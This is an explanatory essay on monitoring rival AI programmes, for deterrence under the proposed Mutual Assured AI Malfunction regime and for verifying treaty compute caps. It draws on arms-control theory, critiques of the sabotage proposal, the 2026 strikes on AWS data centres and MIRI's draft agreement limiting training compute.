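# Verifying AI programmes for deterrence and for limits: what each requires, and whether one can lead to the other

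## Two reasons to monitor a rival's AI programme, and the trade-off both face

In arms control, verification means finding out whether a state is keeping an agreement. Governments also monitor rivals without any agreement, to learn what they would have to attack or disrupt if a threat grew. Researchers have proposed both kinds of monitoring for artificial intelligence, and both may focus on the same building.

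Two officials from a rival country might want to know about the same large data centre, a warehouse full of specialised chips where a company or a ministry trains AI models. One works in a defence ministry and must judge whether her government could disable the site in time if a dangerous project began there. The other works on an arms-control agreement and must judge whether the site has stayed within an agreed cap. Both want some of the same facts, such as where the building is and how much electricity it draws. The defence official also wants to know where the cooling plant is, how well the operator guards its network and how long repairs would take. The treaty official needs little of this, but he wants to know how many chips the building holds, what they have been running, and whether there is another, undisclosed building.

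Monitoring for deterrence means collecting information so that a government can notice and disable a rival's dangerous AI project in time. Information can also be collected to judge whether a state is keeping to an agreed cap or ban, which is called verification of limits.

### Terms that both officials use

The treaty official's cap will probably apply to compute, the calculation that developers use to train or run AI. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. In a training run, developers pass large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it does its task well. The total FLOP is a rough measure of the run's size. A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A compute cap limits either a run's total FLOP or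 the number of chips that a state or site may hold. To verify a reported total, the official would need to check the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and the operator could misreport any of these.

A government can learn about a rival's AI programme in three ways. The rival can make a declaration, which is a formal statement of what it has and where. It can allow on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors enter a facility. Or the government can gather information without permission, through photography, interception or theft. The defence official depends mostly on the third, since few governments would let a rival inspect their facilities to learn how to attack them.

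Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. A state deters by denial when it makes the act look likely to fail, and by punishment when it threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly deterrence by denial, because a government that expects a rival to wreck its training run has little to gain by starting one. Under mutual vulnerability, each side can do the other grave harm and neither can prevent it, which gives both a reason for caution. Nuclear-armed states have been in this position for decades. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance, would extend mutual vulnerability to data centres.

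Karl Mueller doubts that the idea transfers easily, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of essays about the race to build AI that matches people at most economically valuable work (AGI). He thinks nuclear vulnerability may be a special case because a few warheads do so much damage. The American AI sector is large, redundant and mostly privately owned, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be hard physically and politically. A state also cannot maximise both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. He adds that openness about a technology may calm a rival's suspicions but also improve that rival's ability to attack.

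### False alarms and missed violations

Either official can raise a false alarm, by reporting a dangerous project or a breach where there is none, or miss a violation, by failing to report a real one.

For the defence official, a false alarm may end in an attack on a harmless building. Her government would have damaged a rival's property, perhaps killed people, and invited retaliation. A miss could be worse still if the rival goes on to complete a system that gives it lasting dominance. Sabotage helps only before the project is complete, so each week she spends gathering better evidence leaves less time to use it, which pushes her towards acting on thin evidence. As the editors write in their introduction to Kreps and colleagues, a leader who believes that a rival is close to a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is not technically feasible.

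The treaty official usually has more room for error. If something looks wrong, he can ask for an explanation or a second visit, and a false alarm leads at first to an unfair accusation. But an inspectorate that makes two hundred visits a year and wrongly flags one in a hundred will accuse a fully compliant state about twice a year, and that state may start to wonder what it gains by complying. The official can also tolerate missing small violations as long as he would catch large ones. A few hundred undeclared chips change little, but a hidden site large enough for breakout, meaning a decisive lead won before others can respond, would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

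### Why states refuse deals that would benefit them

Both officials need a rival's secrets, and the rival has honest as well as dishonest reasons to keep them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory of arms control on that problem. Arming is expensive, so two states that can foresee where an arms race will leave them would both do better to agree on that outcome and save the money. A state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect, so the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, fear of cheating, leaves open why states so often refuse inspection.

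In their model, state B may arm and state A monitors. In each period, the two bargain over a set of disputed issues. A either takes a costly action against B, such as sanctions, limited strikes, invasion or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and may then secretly invest in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If B has invested, A finds out with probability τ, which is higher when B is open than when A has only its own spies and satellites. There are no false alarms, so A never wrongly believes that B has invested. Coe and Vaynman add in a note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, although deals get harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state may be punished even if it complies.

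Without a deal, B arms, because a stronger B can demand a better settlement. A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race, and both outcomes waste resources. B also keeps its programme closed to inspection, because openness would help A in a fight, and A would use the advantage to offer less or to attack. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that B is not hiding its intention to arm, since everyone in this situation already knows it.

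A deal beats this if the two sides can share the waste they avoid. Call that saving *S*. A spends part of it on rewarding B for restraint and threatens to take the reward away if it catches B arming. B will resist the temptation to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished, and δ discounts payoffs that arrive next period. The right-hand side is the temptation: the expected gain from trying to arm, less its cost. The bracket on the left is the chance that A learns of the attempt, either because it succeeds, which A cannot fail to notice, or because it fails and the monitoring picks it up. Write *L* for the lowest τ that satisfies the inequality. If A's own spies and satellites already reach *L*, the two can sign what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. *L* rises when B could arm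 quickly or would gain a great deal by it. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than a limit of zero, because cheating on the lower limit would shift the balance of power more.

When A cannot monitor B well enough by its own means, B can open its programme to A, and the two can try for an open deal. If opening up did B no harm, a deal would always exist, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. A would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of the race.

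In practice opening does cost B something. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help in an attack on the base. As τ rises, A's prospects in a conflict improve, and above some level *H* it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the bargain. B can foresee this and refuses. An open deal therefore needs a level of access that is revealing enough and still safe:

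*L* ≤ *H*

Suppose that A needs at least a 60 per cent chance of catching B cheating in any period, but that access giving it more than a 40 per cent chance would tempt it to strike. No level of access meets both conditions, so the two arm or fight even though both would have preferred a deal. If a new sensor let A reach a 70 per cent chance of detection without being tempted to strike, they could sign a deal with access that gave A a chance between 60 and 70 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

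The severity of the trade-off depends on what else an inspector would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Producing the material is slow and takes place at a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, could happen at many military bases and looks like conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to enter the bases. Inspection is also less risky where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports much of what an inspector could learn. By those standards, a commercial data centre in an open society looks fairly easy to inspect, while a military one in a closed society does not. Even the commercial site holds things worth stealing, however, including trained models.

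The theory fits the treaty official's problem directly, because for him information that would help an attack is an unwanted by-product of checking the cap. The defence official's whole purpose is to get that information, which is what sets the ceiling *H*, so a government would need a strong reason to supply it. Advocates of mutual vulnerability can reply that the rival's sites would be just as exposed. But Coe and Vaynman report similar results for a version of the model in which both sides can arm and both accept monitoring, so symmetry alone does not remove the trade-off.

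### Three historical settings

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the US-Soviet rivalry during the Cold War. They argue that when Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide, its government obstructed inspectors to protect the regime.

The interwar case is the clearest, because the same states succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. The Washington and London Naval Treaties limited large warships without providing for inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty had no real doubt about how many ships a rival had or what guns they carried. A small excess in tonnage might escape notice, but a large one would not, and the Admiralty found that acceptable.

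Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because factories that made commercial planes could switch to bombers and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. The Allies had imposed such inspectors on Germany after 1919, and British and French officials thought they had worked, but Britain refused to accept them itself. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty believed that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A rival that took Britain's refusal as a sign of cheating would have been wrong, because Britain was hiding weakness.

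Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report that already described this dilemma. More thorough inspections would let the Soviets conceal less, but would also make the United States reveal more. Most later agreements covered only what each side could monitor on its own, and the two sides used inspections only where both judged the risk to be mild.

The arms races in these settings make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the racing the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off accounts for a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. Their three settings, chosen for variety, make that plausible but do not establish it. The settings provide stronger evidence that officials in very different governments saw the problem and argued about it in these terms.

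### Whether new technology helps

Satellites made some Cold War arms limits possible by letting each side see more without the other's help. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, finds that whether newer technologies can do the same depends on the technology, and she is mostly pessimistic. She asks whether each one lets a state see more from outside without consent, whether it helps the monitored state hide things, and whether it allows what she calls demonstrable control. A tool allows this if the monitoring side can limit what it collects and prove to the other side that it has done so. Human inspectors offer little of this control, because a host can choose the route but cannot stop them from looking around or remembering what they saw. With a fixed camera, both sides can agree on the resolution and the line of sight.

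Small commercial satellites work well because they watch from outside, are cheap, and produce pictures that a government can show to others without exposing its own spy satellites. Drones help a state that spies alone, but they are risky as an agreed inspection tool because the host cannot easily tell where a drone has strayed or what it recorded. 3D printing makes banned parts easier to produce in small, scattered workshops, but its digital files could let a state prove what it has and has not made.

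Vaynman judges that using AI for monitoring makes agreements less likely. AI speeds up the reading of satellite images, but a monitored state could no longer tell which harmless-looking details might reveal a secret when combined. The monitoring state could reassure it only by revealing how its algorithms work, which is itself sensitive. Some of her technical evidence is dated, including the examples of stickers that fool image classifiers, but the difficulty of proving what a tool does not collect doesn't depend on those examples. She suggests that rivals build such tools together from the start, as American and Soviet experts sometimes did.

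No instrument can fully remove the trade-off. Vaynman observes that if a treaty obliges a state to reveal where its bases are, the list it gives inspectors is also a list of targets. Commercial satellites reduce this problem a little, because a location that anyone can photograph is no longer much of a secret. The locations of large data centres may well be known already. The location of a small or buried one would still be secret, so a state would give up more by declaring it.

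### Where AI falls among other technologies

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues. They draw on their earlier comparison of the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years, and two properties matter most. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. When it is low, inspectors need more access to be sure, which raises *L*. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, each visit exposes more information unrelated to the treaty, which lowers *H*.

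The naval powers could do without inspectors, even though ships were everywhere, because warships are easy to tell from merchant ships. An enrichment plant can serve a power station or a bomb, and only close inspection will show which. But the nuclear industry is confined to its own sites, where an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could tolerate inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). AI combines both difficulties, since the same model may plan deliveries or coordinate drones, and it may run anywhere. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, at least for large general-purpose models. They argue that inspectors would probably have to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for use.

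That argument is strongest against a ban on military uses, where an inspector must find out what a model is for. Inspectors need to learn less to verify a compute cap. In principle, they can count chips and add up FLOP without reading the algorithm, and a very large data centre is hard to disguise as something else. The chapter leaves open whether they can confirm the count without seeing much more, which is partly an engineering question.

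Instead of a treaty on AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, or run them on separate hardware and isolated networks. Rocketry is a partial precedent. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved their long-range missiles into hardened silos so that they would survive in war, while civilian launchers stayed above ground. This also made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as access to government customers.

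Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that the cartel would need three conditions. Being first to AGI must not give any state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries, blurring the line between military and civilian systems must not bring large or lasting gains, and the rules must not force companies to reveal information that would weaken them. People who want to monitor for deterrence doubt that the first condition holds, because the case for threatening sabotage rests on the fear that a lead in AI could be decisive. If that fear is right, then by Vaynman and Volpe's own account the temptation to cheat may be too great for the cartel to form.

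A declaration written to verify a treaty would also give a rival much of the target list it needs for deterrence. If a state instead left a site exposed to support deterrence, a treaty official would see a building and very little of what had run inside it. Neither the theory nor the AI literature has settled whether access that a state grants for one purpose serves the other, but rivals have faced versions of this problem with missiles, weapons laboratories and nuclear plants, and their experience bears on the answer.

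## The 2025 proposal to keep AI projects visible and open to sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper of March 2025. Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their chapter on deterrence explains why states would sabotage a rival's attempt to get superintelligence first, and how states might keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war.

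### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

A state that is behind in the race has two things to fear. A leader that builds and controls superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and perhaps make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If the leader loses control of it, every country is in danger, including the leader's allies. A promise of peaceful use would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia.

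The proposal's main concern is intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI research designs the next generation of AI, unlike today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. Critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could win a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that fully automated its research could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. The case for sabotage depends heavily on this forecast.

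*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible responses that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They believe that a capable state could almost always find some way to disable a rival's project, because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, give off a great deal of heat and are very hard to bury. They argue that the AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, even without a signed agreement.

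Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that this threat may not deter. A state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has wrecked, so it has little to lose by trying. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and puts the burden of a serious attempt at 5. If sabotage only returns it to where it would have been without trying, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5 per cent. To deter it, the rival would have to be at least 95 per cent sure of noticing and stopping the attempt. If a failed attempt also brought sanctions or damage that the government counted as a loss of 50, trying would be worthwhile only above a chance of about 37 per cent, and the rival would need to be only about 63 per cent sure. Heavier punishment can therefore deter even when monitoring is weaker.

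Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM need not stop every attempt to be useful. A determined state would have to divert money from research to protection, and rivals could step up their interference gradually to show how serious they were. If the state ignored all this, its rivals would know its intentions and could justifiably consider stronger measures. At that point, though, rivals would be threatening more than the sabotage of a project, with more of the risk of war that the escalation ladder was supposed to contain.

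### The measures for keeping the threat stable

The paper's model for maintaining MAIM is the ABM Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. The AI counterpart would be formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres. These would keep the sites open to attack but would not reveal to a rival what the chips inside are doing. Someone would also have to verify that both sides were complying. Satellites can detect a large excavation but not improved network security, and few operators would let a foreign official confirm that their systems were still easy to break into. Hendrycks and Khoja state the restriction more narrowly, asking states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. They do not say how to distinguish such hardening from ordinary security.

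Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose that states build large data centres far from cities, mainly to spare civilians if an attack comes. Isolated sites are easier to find and watch as well.

Two further measures apply to the state that might attack. It should make its escalation ladder clear in advance, so that the other side does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Here the information flows from the potential attacker to the developer. The potential attacker should also improve its cyber capabilities, so that it has an option short of missiles. Cyberattacks require knowledge of the rival's people, software and networks, and gathering that knowledge is far more intrusive than finding out where the building is.

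Even with all this, the defence official from the previous section would be able to destroy a site but might not know whether she should, because most data centres run ordinary services such as chatbots. The paper therefore says that states should distinguish "destabilizing AI projects" from acceptable use. It adds that the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not decide on the basis of spying alone. An inspector who wants to know what the chips have been running needs the same information as the treaty official. Under this proposal, however, a host's refusal to allow inspection might itself count as a reason to attack.

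The model for mutual observation is the Open Skies Treaty. Its members, which included the United States and Russia until they left in 2020 and 2021 respectively, flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs. They agreed on the sensors beforehand, and officials from the host country flew along. The analogy works well for finding sites and watching new construction, but poorly for telling what a site is for. A missile launcher can be identified from a photograph, but a data centre looks much the same from the air whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Its heat and power use indicate how hard the chips are working but reveal little about the purpose.

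The paper next suggests that AI systems might inspect a facility in place of people and report only a verdict, an idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call speculative. They write that such inspectors could confirm that a project keeps to its "declared constraints", which shifts the proposal from deterrence to verification of limits. Up to this point, nobody has declared any constraints. One side has threatened to sabotage whatever alarms it, and the other has to guess what that will be. A verdict of compliance requires a rule that both sides understand in the same way and a procedure for handling disagreements about it. The chapter supplies neither and presents the inspection as one more way to keep deterrence stable.

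Joint off-switches raise the same difficulty. They would let either side disable the other's project without explosives or hacking. But a switch works only on the chips connected to it, so the two sides would need an inventory of chips and some assurance that it was complete. Verifying a treaty cap on compute would require the same two things. An off-switch would also require each side to trust the other not to use it for commercial or military advantage.

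Hendrycks and Khoja are more open about the change of purpose in their 2025 reply. They write that deterrence can start from what each nation can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification", backed by the threat to disable projects that violate agreements. Whether a threat leads to a treaty is a separate dispute. *Superintelligence Strategy* ends by predicting that AI will make the major powers richer and give them more to lose from conflict, so that relations may ease into détente. The powers could then allow a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits. MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence until states can build it together, and that last stage would need far more access to one another's research than bombing a project would.

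### Whether rivals could see enough

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the proposal's aim but doubts that states could observe one another well enough for it to work. His 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and that later published the reply.

Analysts can track chips, computing power and data centres, but these are a poor guide to AI progress because better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. Arnold gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than comparable American models, and it surprised senior officials in Washington. An analyst relying on hardware would have missed it. The same analyst might also wrongly conclude that China was surging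 ahead if it stockpiled advanced chips only to prepare a national cloud service.

Rapid progress makes both mistakes more dangerous. MAIM needs a period when a project is visibly threatening but unfinished, and a sudden breakthrough could shorten that period to almost nothing. A government that suspects such a breakthrough faces the defence official's choice between waiting and acting on thin evidence, and each side knows the other faces the same choice. A side that expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success has a reason to attack first, and the other side can work that out.

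Arnold adds that development is spread across at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, with more in allied countries, and that several of them work from multiple sites. Chinese spies probably have the easier task, because American companies have been lax about security and China's counterintelligence services face fewer legal restraints, though American analysts get some help from Chinese firms that publish their models openly. If one side can see much more than the other, their vulnerability is only weakly mutual. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that AI-assisted inspection will help once development is less centralised, but Arnold points out that the tools may not exist when they are needed.

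Finally, the spying could itself provoke a crisis. An agent sent to find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can also steal its designs. The laboratory's government cannot know which he came for, and it may not care. It will tighten secrecy in response and may spread false information that understates its progress to avoid sabotage, both of which make the next estimate less accurate. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly tolerated some espionage, but Arnold notes that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

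Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. They argue that this does not count against MAIM, because any race to superintelligence would have the same problems. States would spy on one another and consider sabotage even without a doctrine. They think MAIM adds measures that make the existing danger more manageable.

The first half of this has some formal support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts by modelling the race between the United States and China as a single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, yet the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. That fits the claim that the temptation comes from the race. It fits less well with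 the hope of stability, because deterrence works when players threaten sabotage without having to carry it out, and in this equilibrium they do carry it out. A game played once also leaves little room for deterrence, which needs players who expect to meet again.

The second half of the reply has to be judged by comparison: would a race with MAIM produce fewer mistaken attacks than one without it? Let *p* be the probability, in a government's own estimate, that a rival's project is a real bid for dominance. Let *D* be the loss if it is real and goes ahead, and *C* the cost of attacking it, including any retaliation. If the government must decide now, and the attack is sure to work, it does better to attack when

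*p* > *C*/*D*

If *D* is twenty times *C*, the threshold is 5 per cent, and of twenty projects that just reach it, nineteen would be harmless. This is true with or without a doctrine, as Hendrycks and Khoja say. Their measures would affect mistaken attacks in different ways. Inspections would make *p* more accurate. Understandings against fortification would let a government wait, because a site that is vulnerable today would still be vulnerable next month, and that may be the strongest argument for them. But better cyber weapons lower *C*, and so would greater acceptance among states of efforts to disrupt a rival's project, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect. If *C* falls by half, the threshold drops to 2.5 per cent, and mistaken attacks would be milder but more frequent.

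The reply also only partly answers Arnold's point about espionage. Governments spy anyway, but a doctrine that depends on being able to disable a project at short notice requires them to maintain constant access to one another's networks.

The disagreement about speed is mostly factual. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections, which they don't name, give months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if a recursion would be faster. But a rival can respond only after recognising the recursion, which could be hard because the automated research might run on the same chips as the assisted research before it. If a recursion took six months, and analysts needed three to be sure of it and leaders another two to agree on a response, one month would be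 left to act. An earlier red line would allow more time but would also catch a larger number of ordinary projects.

### Sabotage as a policy option in 2026

By August 2026 the idea had reached a mainstream Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works there, examines the idea in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is near or already exists, and considers the choices the United States and China would face when both are pursuing it, when one is close to achieving it, when only one has it, and when both do.

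The options Stokes describes for a state that is behind resemble the MAIM ladder. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems "through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. In his summary, he recommends that officials rehearse the decision in an exercise to learn at what point Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project and by what means, although the TechRadar title makes it sound as if he recommends an attack. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which cites the South China Morning Post, he wants Washington to work out what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive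 measures.

That is close to Arnold's problem, and Stokes concedes much of it. He wants a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and key thresholds in the performance of leading systems, but he warns that its arrival might be "neither discrete nor observable". In that case, a government might not know which of his four phases it was in. He also disputes the premise that makes sabotage look urgent, which is that AGI automatically brings dominance. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this might not always work. If he is right, *D* is smaller and the case for attacking on thin evidence is weaker. Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, which would give a Chinese security service some reason to assume the worst about American spies.

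*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a comment in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likens talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It raises the question of where this would end if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could become a "strategic threat". MAIM depends on rivals understanding the threat of sabotage as self-defence. This reaction gives no sign that they would, though one newspaper comment is not government policy.

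### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

How badly an attack would disable a large data centre was mostly a theoretical question until 2026. After the United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on 28 February that year, Iran struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

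AWS said that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Its statements, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), describe structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Customers began reporting failures on 1 March, and 404 Media counted around 60 AWS services down.

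The damage spread so far because of the network's design. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centres that back one another up. This protects against a fire or a power cut in one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack took out two of the UAE's three zones at once, so customers who had copied their data from one zone to another could lose both copies.

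Many users nevertheless recovered quickly. In the first days, the business news outlet EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing firm Careem and the delivery service Talabat were working again, and that other companies were moving to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. The app and contact centre of the bank ADCB were still down. EnterpriseAM's own website had also gone down, and the outlet restored it by moving it to another region and filling in the missing data by hand from local copies.

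The buildings have taken much longer to repair. On 30 April AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to last several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE's three zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere by September.

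A few drones can therefore put a large data centre out of action for more than half a year. The evidence that drones could stop an AI project is weaker, because the damaged sites were general-purpose cloud data centres and most of their work moved to other buildings. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a developer with a recent copy and enough spare chips in another country could resume training there. But few organisations have a second cluster as large as their biggest one, and a training run would be harder to relocate than a delivery app. To estimate the delay, the defence official would need to know about the backups and spare capacity as well as the building.

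Claims about the strikes' military effect are also uncertain. TechRadar states that the strikes knocked American warfighting capabilities offline. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* is more cautious. It notes that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, but that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

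The UAE has responded by revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and is considering dispersed sites with underground and blast-resistant construction, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Burying the sites would add to an already high cost, as Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, and nearby air defences are another possibility. Although the UAE would be guarding against a neighbour's drones rather than preparing a bid for dominance, its bunkers would look the same from above as ones built to hide an intelligence recursion. The understandings against fortification that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose would have to cover both.

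## A draft treaty that caps AI training, and what its inspectors must confirm

Under MAIM, each government decides which of its rival's projects are too dangerous to leave alone. A treaty has to settle that in advance, in terms that inspectors can check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt at such a treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, published it in November 2025. Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, and his colleagues believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards one, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing AI. Most of the design would work equally well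 for a looser cap.

### The limits and the reasons for them

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their draft instead limits compute, which a developer can estimate beforehand. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. It sets four limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses.

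| Limit | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Above this, a developer must report a training run in advance and get approval |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Above this, nobody may give further training to a model that predates the agreement |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Above this, nobody may train a new model |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must sit in a declared and monitored facility |

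The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train strong models of August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. Reaching the reporting limit of 10²² FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far looked harmless.

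The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can forbid people to modify those copies heavily, though it cannot recall them.

The cluster rule is based on the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach the reporting limit but would struggle to reach the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would leave less room for cheating, but small clusters are hard to find, and Scher and colleagues admit that even 16 will be a challenge.

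In April 2026 a MIRI researcher conceded that a developer could evade the rule by spreading one training run over many small sites, each below the limit. The draft already forbade this, but inspectors who found one such site would have struggled to show that it was part of a larger run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announces an extra limit on a cluster's total memory, equal to that of 16 H100s, which would nearly double the cost of this kind of evasion. That estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. The same evasion is a problem for any limit defined by cluster size, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also points out.

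### One chip from factory to scrapyard

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections, keep the registers and propose changes to the technical rules. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

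Under the draft treaty, AI chip manufacturers must show the technical body's monitors what they produce, from the processor and its memory through to testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that the body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. China's own chip industry is a partial exception. Taiwan would probably not sign as a state, but it already accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear sites through a special arrangement, which could serve as a model.

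The technical body must receive 14 days' notice of a chip transfer and approve it before the chip leaves. The authorities at both ends agree with the body on the route, who has custody and who confirms receipt, and inspectors may watch the transfer. The body normally approves sales between members and refuses sales to non-members.

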